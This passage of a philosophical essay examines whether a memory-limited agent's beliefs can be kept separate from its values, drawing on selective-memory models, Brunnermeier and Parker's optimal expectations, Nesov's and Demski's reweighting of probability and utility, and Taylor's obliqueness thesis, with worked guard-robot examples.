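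In 2014, Wendy Parker replied to Winsberg's later version of the argument. She thinks it exaggerates the influence of social values, although her objections don't rule out that influence entirely. Modellers often choose what to work on for reasons that have little to do with social values, such as which process is easiest to add to the existing code or what the group already knows how to do. This weakens the claim about social values, but it does less to defend Jeffrey's view, because a probability that depends on what was easy to program still depends on something other than the evidence.

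Parker's other objection is that scientists don't have to report exact probabilities. They can give coarser estimates that allow for what they don't know about their models. In 2013, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that its highest-emissions scenario would lead to 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming relative to 1986–2005 by the end of the century. The range came from the middle 90% of model results, but the panel gave it a probability of only "at least 66%" to allow for uncertainties that the spread of results might miss. If different modelling priorities had moved the best estimate of that probability from 0.80 to 0.85, the published statement would have stayed the same.

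Coarse estimates therefore protect a report from many small effects of past priorities, but they also make it less useful for some decisions. A city that should raise its sea wall if the probability is above 0.5 can act on "at least 66%". If the threshold is 0.9, the city can't tell from that report whether to raise the wall, and a scientist who wants to help has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to publish a narrower estimate.

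## Does the argument permit wishful thinking?

Letting an agent's values help decide what it remembers raises the worry that it could remember whatever suits it, and so believe what it likes. The obvious reply is that the agent uses its values to choose which questions to record answers to, but takes the answers from the evidence. Agent A stores X because a correct guess about X is worth 10, and it does so whether X is 0 or 1. Its records would be the same even if it badly wanted X to be 1.

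The reply also works for update rules that depend on payoffs. The two-state coin-watcher is slow to leave the H state because it would lose a lot by missing H, and it would be just as slow if it dreaded H. The credences it can draw from its memory states are still correct. But the reply fails when an agent looks at the answer before deciding whether to keep it.

### Keeping the good news

Suppose a robot tries 20 electrical sockets, of which 10 work and 10 are dead. It records every working socket, so it can recharge there again, but only half the dead ones. This is a sensible way to save space. Later its owner asks what share of the sockets work. The robot counts the 10 working and 5 dead sockets in its records and answers 67%, although the true share is 50%.

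The robot had no wish for a high figure. It selected its records for one purpose and then treated them as a fair sample for another. If it knows its own filter, it can undo the damage by counting each dead socket twice:

$$\frac{10}{10 + 2 \times 5} = 50\%.$$

This is exact only if the robot kept exactly half of the dead sockets. If it tossed a coin for each one, it might have kept three and estimated 62.5%, or kept seven and estimated 42%. Storing the total number of sockets it tried would remove this error, since 20 tried minus 10 working leaves 10 dead.

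An agent that knows what its filter removes also can't use it to make itself more optimistic. Suppose the guard robot deletes every report that the door is unlocked and keeps every report that it is locked. If the robot knows this, and knows that a report was due, it can infer from an empty file that the door is unlocked.

The earlier results on selection assumed that the agent knows how it chose its records. Blackwell's theorem, for example, assumes that an agent makes the best use of what it has stored, which requires this knowledge.

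### Where selective memory leads

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, worked out what happens in the long run to an agent that lacks this knowledge. In each period, their agent chooses an action and sees an outcome. It may be more likely to recall some past outcomes than others, and it forms its beliefs as if the outcomes it recalls were the only ones that occurred.

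Let $p^*(y)$ be the true probability of outcome $y$, and $m(y)$ the probability of recalling it. If the agent's actions don't affect the outcomes, and it starts out treating every distribution of outcomes as possible, its beliefs settle on

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{m(y)\,p^*(y)}{\sum_z m(z)\,p^*(z)}.$$

For working sockets this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 67%. More experience only makes the robot more certain of the wrong figure. If it forgot working and dead sockets at the same rate, however high, its estimate would settle on 50%, as long as it recalled some of them.

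Such an agent may reason without error at every step. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models users with imperfect memories, calls agents like this "internally rational" because they act optimally on the beliefs that their corrupted memories support.

An agent that knows it forgets can still be misled. A robot that knows it has lost 5 of its 20 records, but assumes that it loses good and bad ones equally often, still divides 10 by the 15 that remain. Fudenberg and colleagues show that an agent's long-run beliefs will be correct if it knows how often it forgets each kind.

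Partly correcting for a biased memory can lead to a worse choice than not correcting at all. In one of their examples, an agent can do nothing, do a quick job or do a careful one. Its true success rate at the quick job is 20%. The quick job loses 0.6 on average and the careful job loses 0.8, so it should do nothing. The agent recalls all its successes but only 3% of its failures. If it ignores this bias, it may believe its success rate is 89% and choose the quick job. If it thinks it recalls 12% of its failures, it lowers the estimate only to 50%. The careful job then looks best, although it is the worst of the three.

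The agent reaches 50% because it reweights only what it recalls. It remembers every success, so every forgotten attempt must have been a failure. If it also used the number of forgotten attempts, which Fudenberg and colleagues elsewhere assume it knows, it would reach the true 20%.

One distorted belief can also distort others. Suppose someone succeeds half the time but recalls only half their failures, so they estimate their own success rate at 67%. They do half the work on a joint project with a colleague whose true rate is 60%. In the model, the project succeeds 55% of the time, and the person can reconcile this with their 67% estimate only by putting the colleague's rate at 43%. If they respond by taking on three quarters of the work, their estimate of the colleague's rate eventually falls to 10%.

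People do seem to forget bad news in this way. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Zimmermann, published in 2020, in which people took an IQ test and received three pieces of feedback about how they compared with others. Everyone could recall the feedback immediately afterwards. A month later, people who had received bad news were roughly 20% more likely to say that they couldn't recall it, although another answer would have paid better. They had only three pieces of feedback to remember, so efficient use of a limited memory can hardly explain the difference.

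### Imagining the outcomes that matter

Paying more attention to some outcomes than to others can improve an agent's decisions if the agent corrects for the extra attention. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, consider an agent that evaluates an action by imagining a few possible outcomes. If it imagines each outcome as often as it would really occur, its estimate is right on average but may take far too long. In their version of Russian roulette, surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth minus a billion. An agent would have to imagine 51 rounds to have a 99.99% chance of refusing to play. For a one-in-a-million disaster, it would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of imagining the disaster at least once.

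Lieder and colleagues show that the estimate varies least if the agent imagines each outcome $o$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar{u}|,$$

where $p(o)$ is the outcome's probability, $u(o)$ its utility and $\bar{u}$ the action's expected utility. The agent doesn't know $\bar{u}$ in advance, so it uses the average from similar past decisions, or zero. When it averages the outcomes it has imagined, it gives each a weight of $1/|u(o) - \bar{u}|$, which compensates for having imagined extreme outcomes too often.

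Suppose that leaving the back door unchecked loses the guard robot 18 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains it 1. The expected utility is −0.9, so the robot should check the door. With $\bar{u}$ set to zero, it imagines a burglary two thirds of the time. If it imagines three nights, two of them with burglaries, the plain average is about −11.7, but the weighted average is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{18}(-18) + \tfrac{1}{18}(-18) + 1(1)}{\tfrac{1}{18} + \tfrac{1}{18} + 1} = -0.9.$$

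After imagining three nights in this way, the robot correctly decides to check the door 74% of the time. If it imagined burglaries only as often as they occur, it would make the correct decision 27% of the time.

Some bias remains, because the robot can reweight only the outcomes it has imagined. In 30% of cases, all three imagined nights have burglaries, and the robot then treats a burglary as certain. Its estimated probability of a burglary averages 35% instead of the true 10%. With 20 imagined nights, the average falls to about 11%. *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* found a similar improvement in people, who looked at too many rare outcomes but made smaller errors with 20 samples than with 10.

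This bias is not wishful thinking, because the formula makes the agent give as much extra attention to a disaster as to an equally extreme windfall.

Lieder and colleagues also asked people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated suicide by 927% and divorce by 27%. News reports may explain part of this, since an earlier study found that overestimation also increases with media coverage. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* gives the theory only partial support. In its experiment, people who learned from experience acted as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. They did this less when the rare outcomes were also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity.

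### When the belief itself is pleasant

Wishful thinking benefits some agents. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, model agents that enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. An optimistic belief raises such an agent's utility immediately but also leads it to make worse decisions. The optimal beliefs maximise the agent's average well-being over its life, counting both effects.

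In typical cases, a little optimism is worthwhile because the pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to the distortion, while the harm from worse decisions grows with its square. In a simplified example, the true probability of a bonus is 0.5. Believing that it is $x$ adds $10(x - 0.5)$ in pleasure and loses $50(x - 0.5)^2$ through worse decisions. Moving from 0.5 to 0.51 gains 0.1 and loses only 0.005, and the best belief is 0.6. If bad decisions did ten times as much harm, the best belief would be 0.51. If the agent took no pleasure in anticipation, the best belief would be 0.5.

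This optimism doesn't depend on limited capacity, because an agent with unlimited memory and the same tastes would also gain from it. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents accept worse decisions in return for pleasure, whereas Lieder and colleagues accept some bias because it comes with better decisions.

The argument for value-guided memory still can't rule out this kind of wishful thinking. Its last step gives priority to whatever serves the agent's own values. If those include enjoying pleasant beliefs, forgetting bad news may be the best use of the agent's memory, provided it doesn't realize that its memory is selective. Brunnermeier and Parker mention selective memory as one way people could become optimistic, and assume that their agents don't know their beliefs may be biased.

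A defender of the argument who wants to exclude such cases has to restrict which values count, for instance to those that concern what happens in the world rather than what the agent believes. Evidentialists don't need this restriction, because on their view how pleasant a belief is doesn't affect whether it is rational.

### Ignorance that reinforces itself

An agent that takes no pleasure in its beliefs can still misjudge what matters. Suppose a guard robot looks after a back door whose lock jams on half of damp days and never on dry ones, and one day in five is damp. The robot thinks damp makes no difference, so it doesn't record the weather. It learns only that the lock jams one day in ten, apparently at random. Checking the lock loses the robot 1 point and missing a jam loses it 5, so it never checks and loses an average of 0.5 points a day.

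If the robot knew about the damp, it would check on damp days only and lose 0.2 a day. Weather records are therefore worth 0.3 a day, but the robot values them at zero and lacks the records that would correct this estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Schwartzstein in which an agent makes this kind of mistake. It attends to whatever seems informative and remembers everything it notices, but it doesn't realise that it has ignored something relevant.

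*Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* reports a similar pattern in people who pumped up balloons that could burst. Those who had bad luck at first pumped less even after the bad luck ended, so they were less likely to encounter the balloons that could take the most air. More recent experience partly offset this effect. In simulations from *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism*, people who happen to see strong information first may stop looking, so some of the people with the most extreme views have very little information.

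Forgetting sometimes helps an agent go back to the best action. Fudenberg and colleagues consider an agent that gives up the best action after a run of bad luck with it. If the agent remembered the bad luck perfectly, it might avoid that action forever. But if it had five bad experiences and recalls each with a probability of one half, then one time in 32 it will recall none of them, return to its initial good opinion of the action, and try it again.

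### A change of goals

Records that suit one goal may serve another badly. If agent A has stored X and its payoffs then change to B's, its expected payoff is 6, instead of the 10.5 it would have had from storing Y. Thinking harder won't help, because it no longer has Y. An agent can allow for a possible change only if it has considered it. If the probability of the change is below one half, A should still store X.

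Stored conclusions are especially vulnerable to a change in stakes. If the guard robot has stored only "don't bother to check the lock", it cannot tell what to do when the loss from a missed jam rises from 5 to 20. If it has stored the rate of jams, it can work out that it should now check. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice*, note that when the same data bear on many decisions, storing the data is more efficient than storing every belief that might be relevant.

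### Possible safeguards

An agent could protect itself by keeping some records at random, reserving space for surprises it can't explain, or recording what it has dropped.

Random retention has the clearest theoretical support, because forgetting everything at the same rate leaves no long-run bias. An agent could use most of its memory for what it values and keep a small random sample as a check. If it estimates the share of working sockets from ten random records, the estimate will be within 16 percentage points of the truth about two times in three. But ten records have only an 18% chance of including an instance of an event with a probability of 2%, so they offer little protection against rare disasters.

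An agent that relied only on a random sample of memories would also make erratic choices. Fudenberg and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent that always relies on a small random set of memories never stops making mistakes, although it makes serious ones less often. The support for random retention here comes from proofs and calculations, not from direct tests on people or machines.

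The guard robot would learn more about its lock by reserving space for surprises. If it kept a full record of each jam, including the weather, it would find after five jams that all of them had happened on damp days. If damp made no difference, this would happen about once in 3,000 times. But to calculate those odds, the robot has to know that only one day in five is damp. If four days in five were damp, it would happen about a third of the time. A store of surprises is itself a selective memory because it leaves out ordinary days, so the robot needs a random sample of those days to interpret it.

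The robot also has to notice that something is surprising. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that an agent with a selective memory can often explain everything it remembers, so it has little reason to suspect a mistake. The robot that thinks 67% of sockets work would expect about 67 of the next 100 to work but find about 50. It would notice the difference only if it kept a tally that bypassed its usual filter. It would also need a way to ignore camera static, which is unpredictable but not worth explaining. None of the models described here includes a reserve for surprises, so they don't test the case for one, which rests on examples like the lock.

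A tally of dropped records takes little space, since 20 bits are enough to count to a million. The voters modelled in *Memory Manipulation* (2026) have no such tally. They can't see how many signals they have stored or which ones they have failed to recall, so when manipulation makes signals for one side easier to recall and signals for the other side harder, they can't check what they recall against a total. But a tally covers only the categories the agent thought to count. For example, a robot that ignores the weather can count the days whose records it has dropped, but not how many of those days were damp.

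Some evidence from people indirectly supports keeping better records. Fudenberg and colleagues report a 2021 study by Walters and Fernbach in which investors were 10% less likely to recall an investment that had lost money than one that had made money. The investors were less overconfident when they relied less on memory. This supports checking memory against another source, but the study didn't test whether a short tally of what an agent has dropped would be enough.

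## Can a limited agent's beliefs still be separated from its values?

When the guard robot decides which records to keep, its values affect its beliefs, but we can still tell the two apart. The inseparability claim is that a bounded agent's beliefs and values can't be separated in this way. Much of the case for it starts from the fact that, however long we watch an agent act, many different pairs of credences and utilities will fit everything it does.

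### One set of choices, many descriptions

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two possible worlds, and an action has a utility of 4 in the first world and 1 in the second. Its expected utility is 2.5. Now double the weight of the first world and halve all the utilities there. The credences become 2/3 and 1/3, and the action's expected utility becomes

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = 1.67.$$

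The same change multiplies the expected utility of every other action by 2/3 as well, so the agent's choices stay the same.

The two descriptions still rank all actions in the same order after new evidence, so the evidence doesn't show which one is right. If an observation is four times as likely in the first world as in the second, the credence of 1/2 rises to 4/5 and the credence of 2/3 rises to 8/9. The evidence is equally strong in both descriptions, since it multiplies the odds by 4 in each. The calculation doesn't involve memory or computing time, so it applies to unlimited agents too.

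Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian Utility*, put this in a more general form. Give each outcome a second weight, $q = p \times u$, its probability multiplied by its utility. The expected utility of an event $A$ is then the ratio of two totals,

$$EU(A) = \frac{Q(A)}{P(A)},$$

where $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ add up the two weights over the outcomes in $A$. If all utilities are positive, $Q$ behaves just like a probability once we rescale it. The two can also be mixed:

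$$p' = \alpha p + (1-\beta)q, \qquad q' = \beta q + (1-\alpha)p.$$

The agent's preferences stay the same if the new weights are positive and $\alpha + \beta$ is greater than 1. (The post's condition, $\alpha > \beta$, doesn't guarantee this.) Nesov concludes that a prior is "half of preference", and that nobody can fully solve the problem of choosing priors without considering values.

Abram Demski's *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* treats $P$ and $Q$ as the two coordinates of a point and rotates all the points together. In his example, an agent can take a left or a right path. It is equally likely to be in Left World, where the left path is better, or Right World, where the right path is better. The table shows the effect of a 30° rotation, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

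| Path and world | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The agent should go left both before and after the rotation. Before it, going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right has −0.25. After it, going left has 0.97 and going right has 0.29. But the rotated beliefs are strange, because the probability of Left World is now 25% if the agent goes left and 69% if it goes right, although the choice of path has nothing to do with which world the agent is in.

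A commenter on the post asked how such a correlation could arise, and was told that it is weird but follows from the axioms of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, on which the example relies. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's model has only events, with no separate consequences, and represents preferences by a ratio of two measures. In Leonard Savage's model, an act leads to a consequence in each state of the world, and a given consequence has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms therefore rule out the rotation, because halving all utilities in one world would make a £10 prize worth less there. However, the agent's choices cannot show that £10 really is worth the same to it in both worlds. Another commenter prefers the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the laws of probability from conditions on consistent belief before introducing utilities.

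Even without Savage's rule, an agent's choices give some information about its credences. In a case based on one of Nesov's, an agent prefers outcome a to b and b to c. If it thinks all three are equally likely, it must prefer the news that "a or c" will happen to the news that "b or c" will. An agent with the opposite preference must therefore have unequal credences. For example, with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, "a or c" has an expected utility of 0.75 and "b or c" has one of 1.33, because "a or c" would most likely turn out to be c.

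The ambiguity matters when somebody wants to correct an agent's beliefs without changing its values. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (Wei Dai, 2009) gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones. Suppose the agent with two possible worlds can also take an action worth 0 in the first world and 4 in the second. It prefers the original action, which has an expected utility of 2.5 rather than 2. If an adviser describes the agent as having a credence of 2/3 in the first world and halved utilities there, and then "corrects" the credence to 1/2, the original action is worth 1.5 and the alternative is still worth 2. The correction reverses the agent's choice although nothing was wrong with its beliefs.

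*Constructing volition*, an early mailing-list reply to Dai, suggests that many equivalent pairs of beliefs and values might be harmless. Its example, multiplying all utilities by the same constant, is harmless, but the adviser's mistake comes from changing utilities in only one world. People often agree about what somebody wants. *Is my result wrong?* attributes this to evolution, which gave people similar ways of reading one another. Shared habits of interpretation can explain the agreement even if brains do not store beliefs and values separately.

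Many combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choices, which limits what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour. The agent may still store its beliefs and values separately. For example, an engineer could build a machine that keeps its credences in one file and its utilities in another, even if a different pair would fit its behaviour equally well.

### The obliqueness thesis

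In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on broader grounds that beliefs and values can't be separated. She was arguing against the orthogonality thesis, which in Nick Bostrom's version says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky also defined a stronger version, in which giving an intelligent agent a particular goal is no harder than computing how to pursue it. An opposite view, which Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, is that final goals converge as intelligence increases.

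Taylor rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the diagonality thesis. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents tend not to divide into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as intelligence grows. Some parts of an agent change as it thinks more, but don't converge on one answer. She guesses that values are about three degrees from being fully determined by intelligence, though she doesn't know exactly what this number measures, and one commenter suggested 60 degrees instead.

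Taylor's argument from bounded rationality deals most directly with limited resources. Exact Bayesian updating and expected utility maximisation, the standard model, take far too much computation in a complex world. Taylor infers that less intelligent agents will tend to have beliefs and preferences far from this model, and that more intelligent ones will come closer to it, partly because others can exploit inconsistent preferences. If this is right, the values an agent can have would depend on how well it can think.

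This shows that many limited agents may have no exact utility function, but it doesn't show that none can. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, but because its time is limited, it must score positions that it cannot analyse to the end. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, a score of 0.5 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. The score combines a belief about the result with the value of that result. A program with unlimited time would not need such scores because it could analyse every game to the end. Limited computing can therefore give an agent quantities that mix beliefs with values, but the chess program also has a separate goal.

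Taylor's second argument uses logical induction, the betting market that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the market's axioms. Their prices are like values in that they can settle at different levels in different markets, but they also change, as beliefs do, when the market computes more and makes them consistent with its other prices. Since it is hard to know in advance which statements these are, Taylor sees no clean way to divide the market into a part that changes with thought and a part that doesn't.

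The argument concerns limited computation, because an agent that saw every consequence at once would have nothing to revise by thinking longer. But the market has unlimited memory, and its prices don't depend on anybody's payoffs. It shows that some beliefs never converge on a single answer, but not that those beliefs contain values. Taylor would extend the market to statements about utility, so that thinking longer would also change the agent's estimates of what outcomes are worth. Someone who defends separation can say that the agent is discovering what its fixed values imply. But where the axioms leave the answer open, there may be nothing to discover, which makes that reply harder to defend.

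Another of Taylor's arguments concerns ontology, an agent's account of what exists. A utility function ranks outcomes described in certain terms, and the agent may later learn that those terms were mistaken. Suppose an agent wants two distant clocks to strike at the same moment. According to relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about whether they did. Once the agent learns this, its goal no longer specifies a single outcome, and it needs a way to translate the goal into the new terms. Taylor finds the known methods of translation unsatisfactory, but says a good one would change her mind.

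Even an agent with unlimited resources that considered every computable hypothesis would have this problem, because its utility function would still need to specify what counts as "the same moment" under each one. Limited memory adds a different connection between concepts and values. If the robot's memory records a door only as open or closed, the robot cannot later act on a preference for finding it ajar rather than wide open. Its values help determine which distinctions are worth keeping, and the distinctions it keeps limit which preferences it can act on.

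The question about bounded agents will remain if only some agents become intelligent enough for all these limits to stop mattering. In a later online exchange, a critic of theories that greater intelligence always wins pointed out that thinking uses energy, so competition can favour agents that are only as intelligent as they need to be. Taylor replied that this would produce a mixture of agents with different levels of intelligence.

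### Designs that keep beliefs and values apart

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. Most of Taylor's arguments are about which combinations of intelligence and values are natural or likely, so they bear mainly on the strong version. They could be right even if someone could build a very intelligent agent with any coherent goal. The distinction between what is possible and what is likely also applies to inseparability. A single bounded agent with separate beliefs and values would refute the claim that no such agent can exist, but such agents might still be rare.

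The selection claim allows a simple design of this kind, in which the robot's values determine which questions it stores and only evidence changes its credences about them.

The design works only if the credences remain reliable after the robot discards the evidence. Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that an agent whose evidence gets worse should keep the beliefs its earlier evidence supported. Otherwise its beliefs would foreseeably become less accurate, and it could manipulate its evidence to become more confident of things it wants to be true.

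Suppose the robot starts with a credence of 0.5 that the door is locked. A click raises this to 0.8, and a rattle that is four times as likely from an unlocked door brings it back to 0.5. If the robot deleted its record of the rattle and recalculated from what remained, it would return to 0.8, so a robot that wanted the door to be locked could raise its credence by choosing what to delete. If it instead keeps the credence of 0.5, deleting the record doesn't change its belief. Schwarz's rule therefore keeps beliefs separate from values, provided that the agent has enough memory to store the credence.

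Limited resources can also be a reason to keep beliefs and values separate. A commenter in Dai's thread tentatively suggests that a probability function and a utility function take less computation than two probability functions, because "you only have to do half of the Bayesian updating". An agent that uses Nesov's two measures has to revise both $P$ and $Q$ after each observation, while one that uses credences and utilities revises only the credences. If the agent distinguishes 1,000 possible worlds, separation means revising 1,000 numbers instead of 2,000. The difference grows with the number of goals. With Nesov's measures, an agent that prepares for ten different goals would need ten versions of $Q$, and would have to revise 11,000 numbers instead of 1,000.

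An agent could do even less work by storing only a score for each action, but it might then be unable to use new evidence. Suppose the guard robot loses 1 by going to lock the back door and has stored an expected loss of 2 for staying where it is. That figure could come from a probability of 0.2 that the door is unlocked and a loss of 10 if it is, or from a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 2.5. Now the robot hears a click that is four times as likely if the door is locked. In the first case the expected loss from staying falls to about 0.59, so the robot should stay. In the second it falls only to 1.25, so the robot should still go. The robot can't work out which to do from the stored score, because the score is 2 in both cases.

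The same comment proposes that separation also helps agents communicate. If two agents have the same prior and trust each other, one can use the other's credence without seeing the evidence behind it. The plant robot can use the guard robot's report that the door is locked with probability 0.8, but it can do little with the report that checking the door isn't worthwhile. The comment suggests that natural selection may therefore have favoured people who shared a prior and differed mainly in their utilities. It offers no evidence that this happened, and the argument that separation saves on updating is also theoretical. Both arguments still count against the assumption that limited resources always make beliefs and values harder to separate.

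### When a small memory favours a mixture

The updating claim supports inseparability more strongly than the selection claim does. Someone who knew only the coin-watcher's rule couldn't tell how much of it reflects prior odds and how much reflects stakes, so the ambiguity that observers face when they study behaviour also applies to the agent's internal workings.

The coin-watcher could avoid this by storing its stakes separately and adjusting its rule to them, but that takes memory. Suppose it has four memory states, or two bits. An error under T carries a loss of 1, and an error under H carries a loss of either 1 or 3, which stays fixed for as long as the agent operates. The agent could use one bit to record which stakes apply and the other to track the coin. Or it could use all four states to track the coin, with a single rule designed for a loss of 3 under H. The table gives the lowest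 expected loss that each design can reach or approach.

| Use of four memory states | Error under H costs 1 | Error under H costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One bit for the stakes, one for the coin | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Both bits for the coin, one fixed rule | **0.085** | **0.125** |

The fixed rule does much better under either set of stakes, even the one it wasn't designed for. For an agent this small, a separate record of its values is a poor use of memory. An agent with 20 states could use half its memory for such a record and still keep its expected loss below 0.001. Larger agents therefore have room for a separate record, which is more useful if their goals may change.

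Even the four-state agent with a fixed rule gives only qualified support to inseparability. Its designer can state the prior and the stakes separately, and anyone who knows the prior and the rule can work out what credence each memory state justifies. But no part of the agent holds its values, and no part holds a credence independently of the rule. If inseparability is a claim about what is inside the agent, it is true here, and this design is better because memory is limited. Not all bounded agents are like this, since the guard robot has separate credences and utilities.

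Taylor argues that human brains are too messy to divide neatly into beliefs and values, and that reflection and language change the values people act on. Participants in Dai's thread discuss a simpler case, a dog that stops barking after barking has brought it pain. One says that the dog now values barking less. Another replies that the dog still wants to avoid pain and has only learned that barking leads to it, so its values haven't changed. A third suggestion is that the brain connections that trigger barking have weakened, which is a change in neither beliefs nor values.

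These accounts make different predictions about a dog that learns, without barking, that the punishment no longer hurts. If it has a belief that barking leads to punishment and a separate aversion to pain, it should start barking again at once. If it has only weaker connections, it should stay quiet until it has barked a few times without being hurt.
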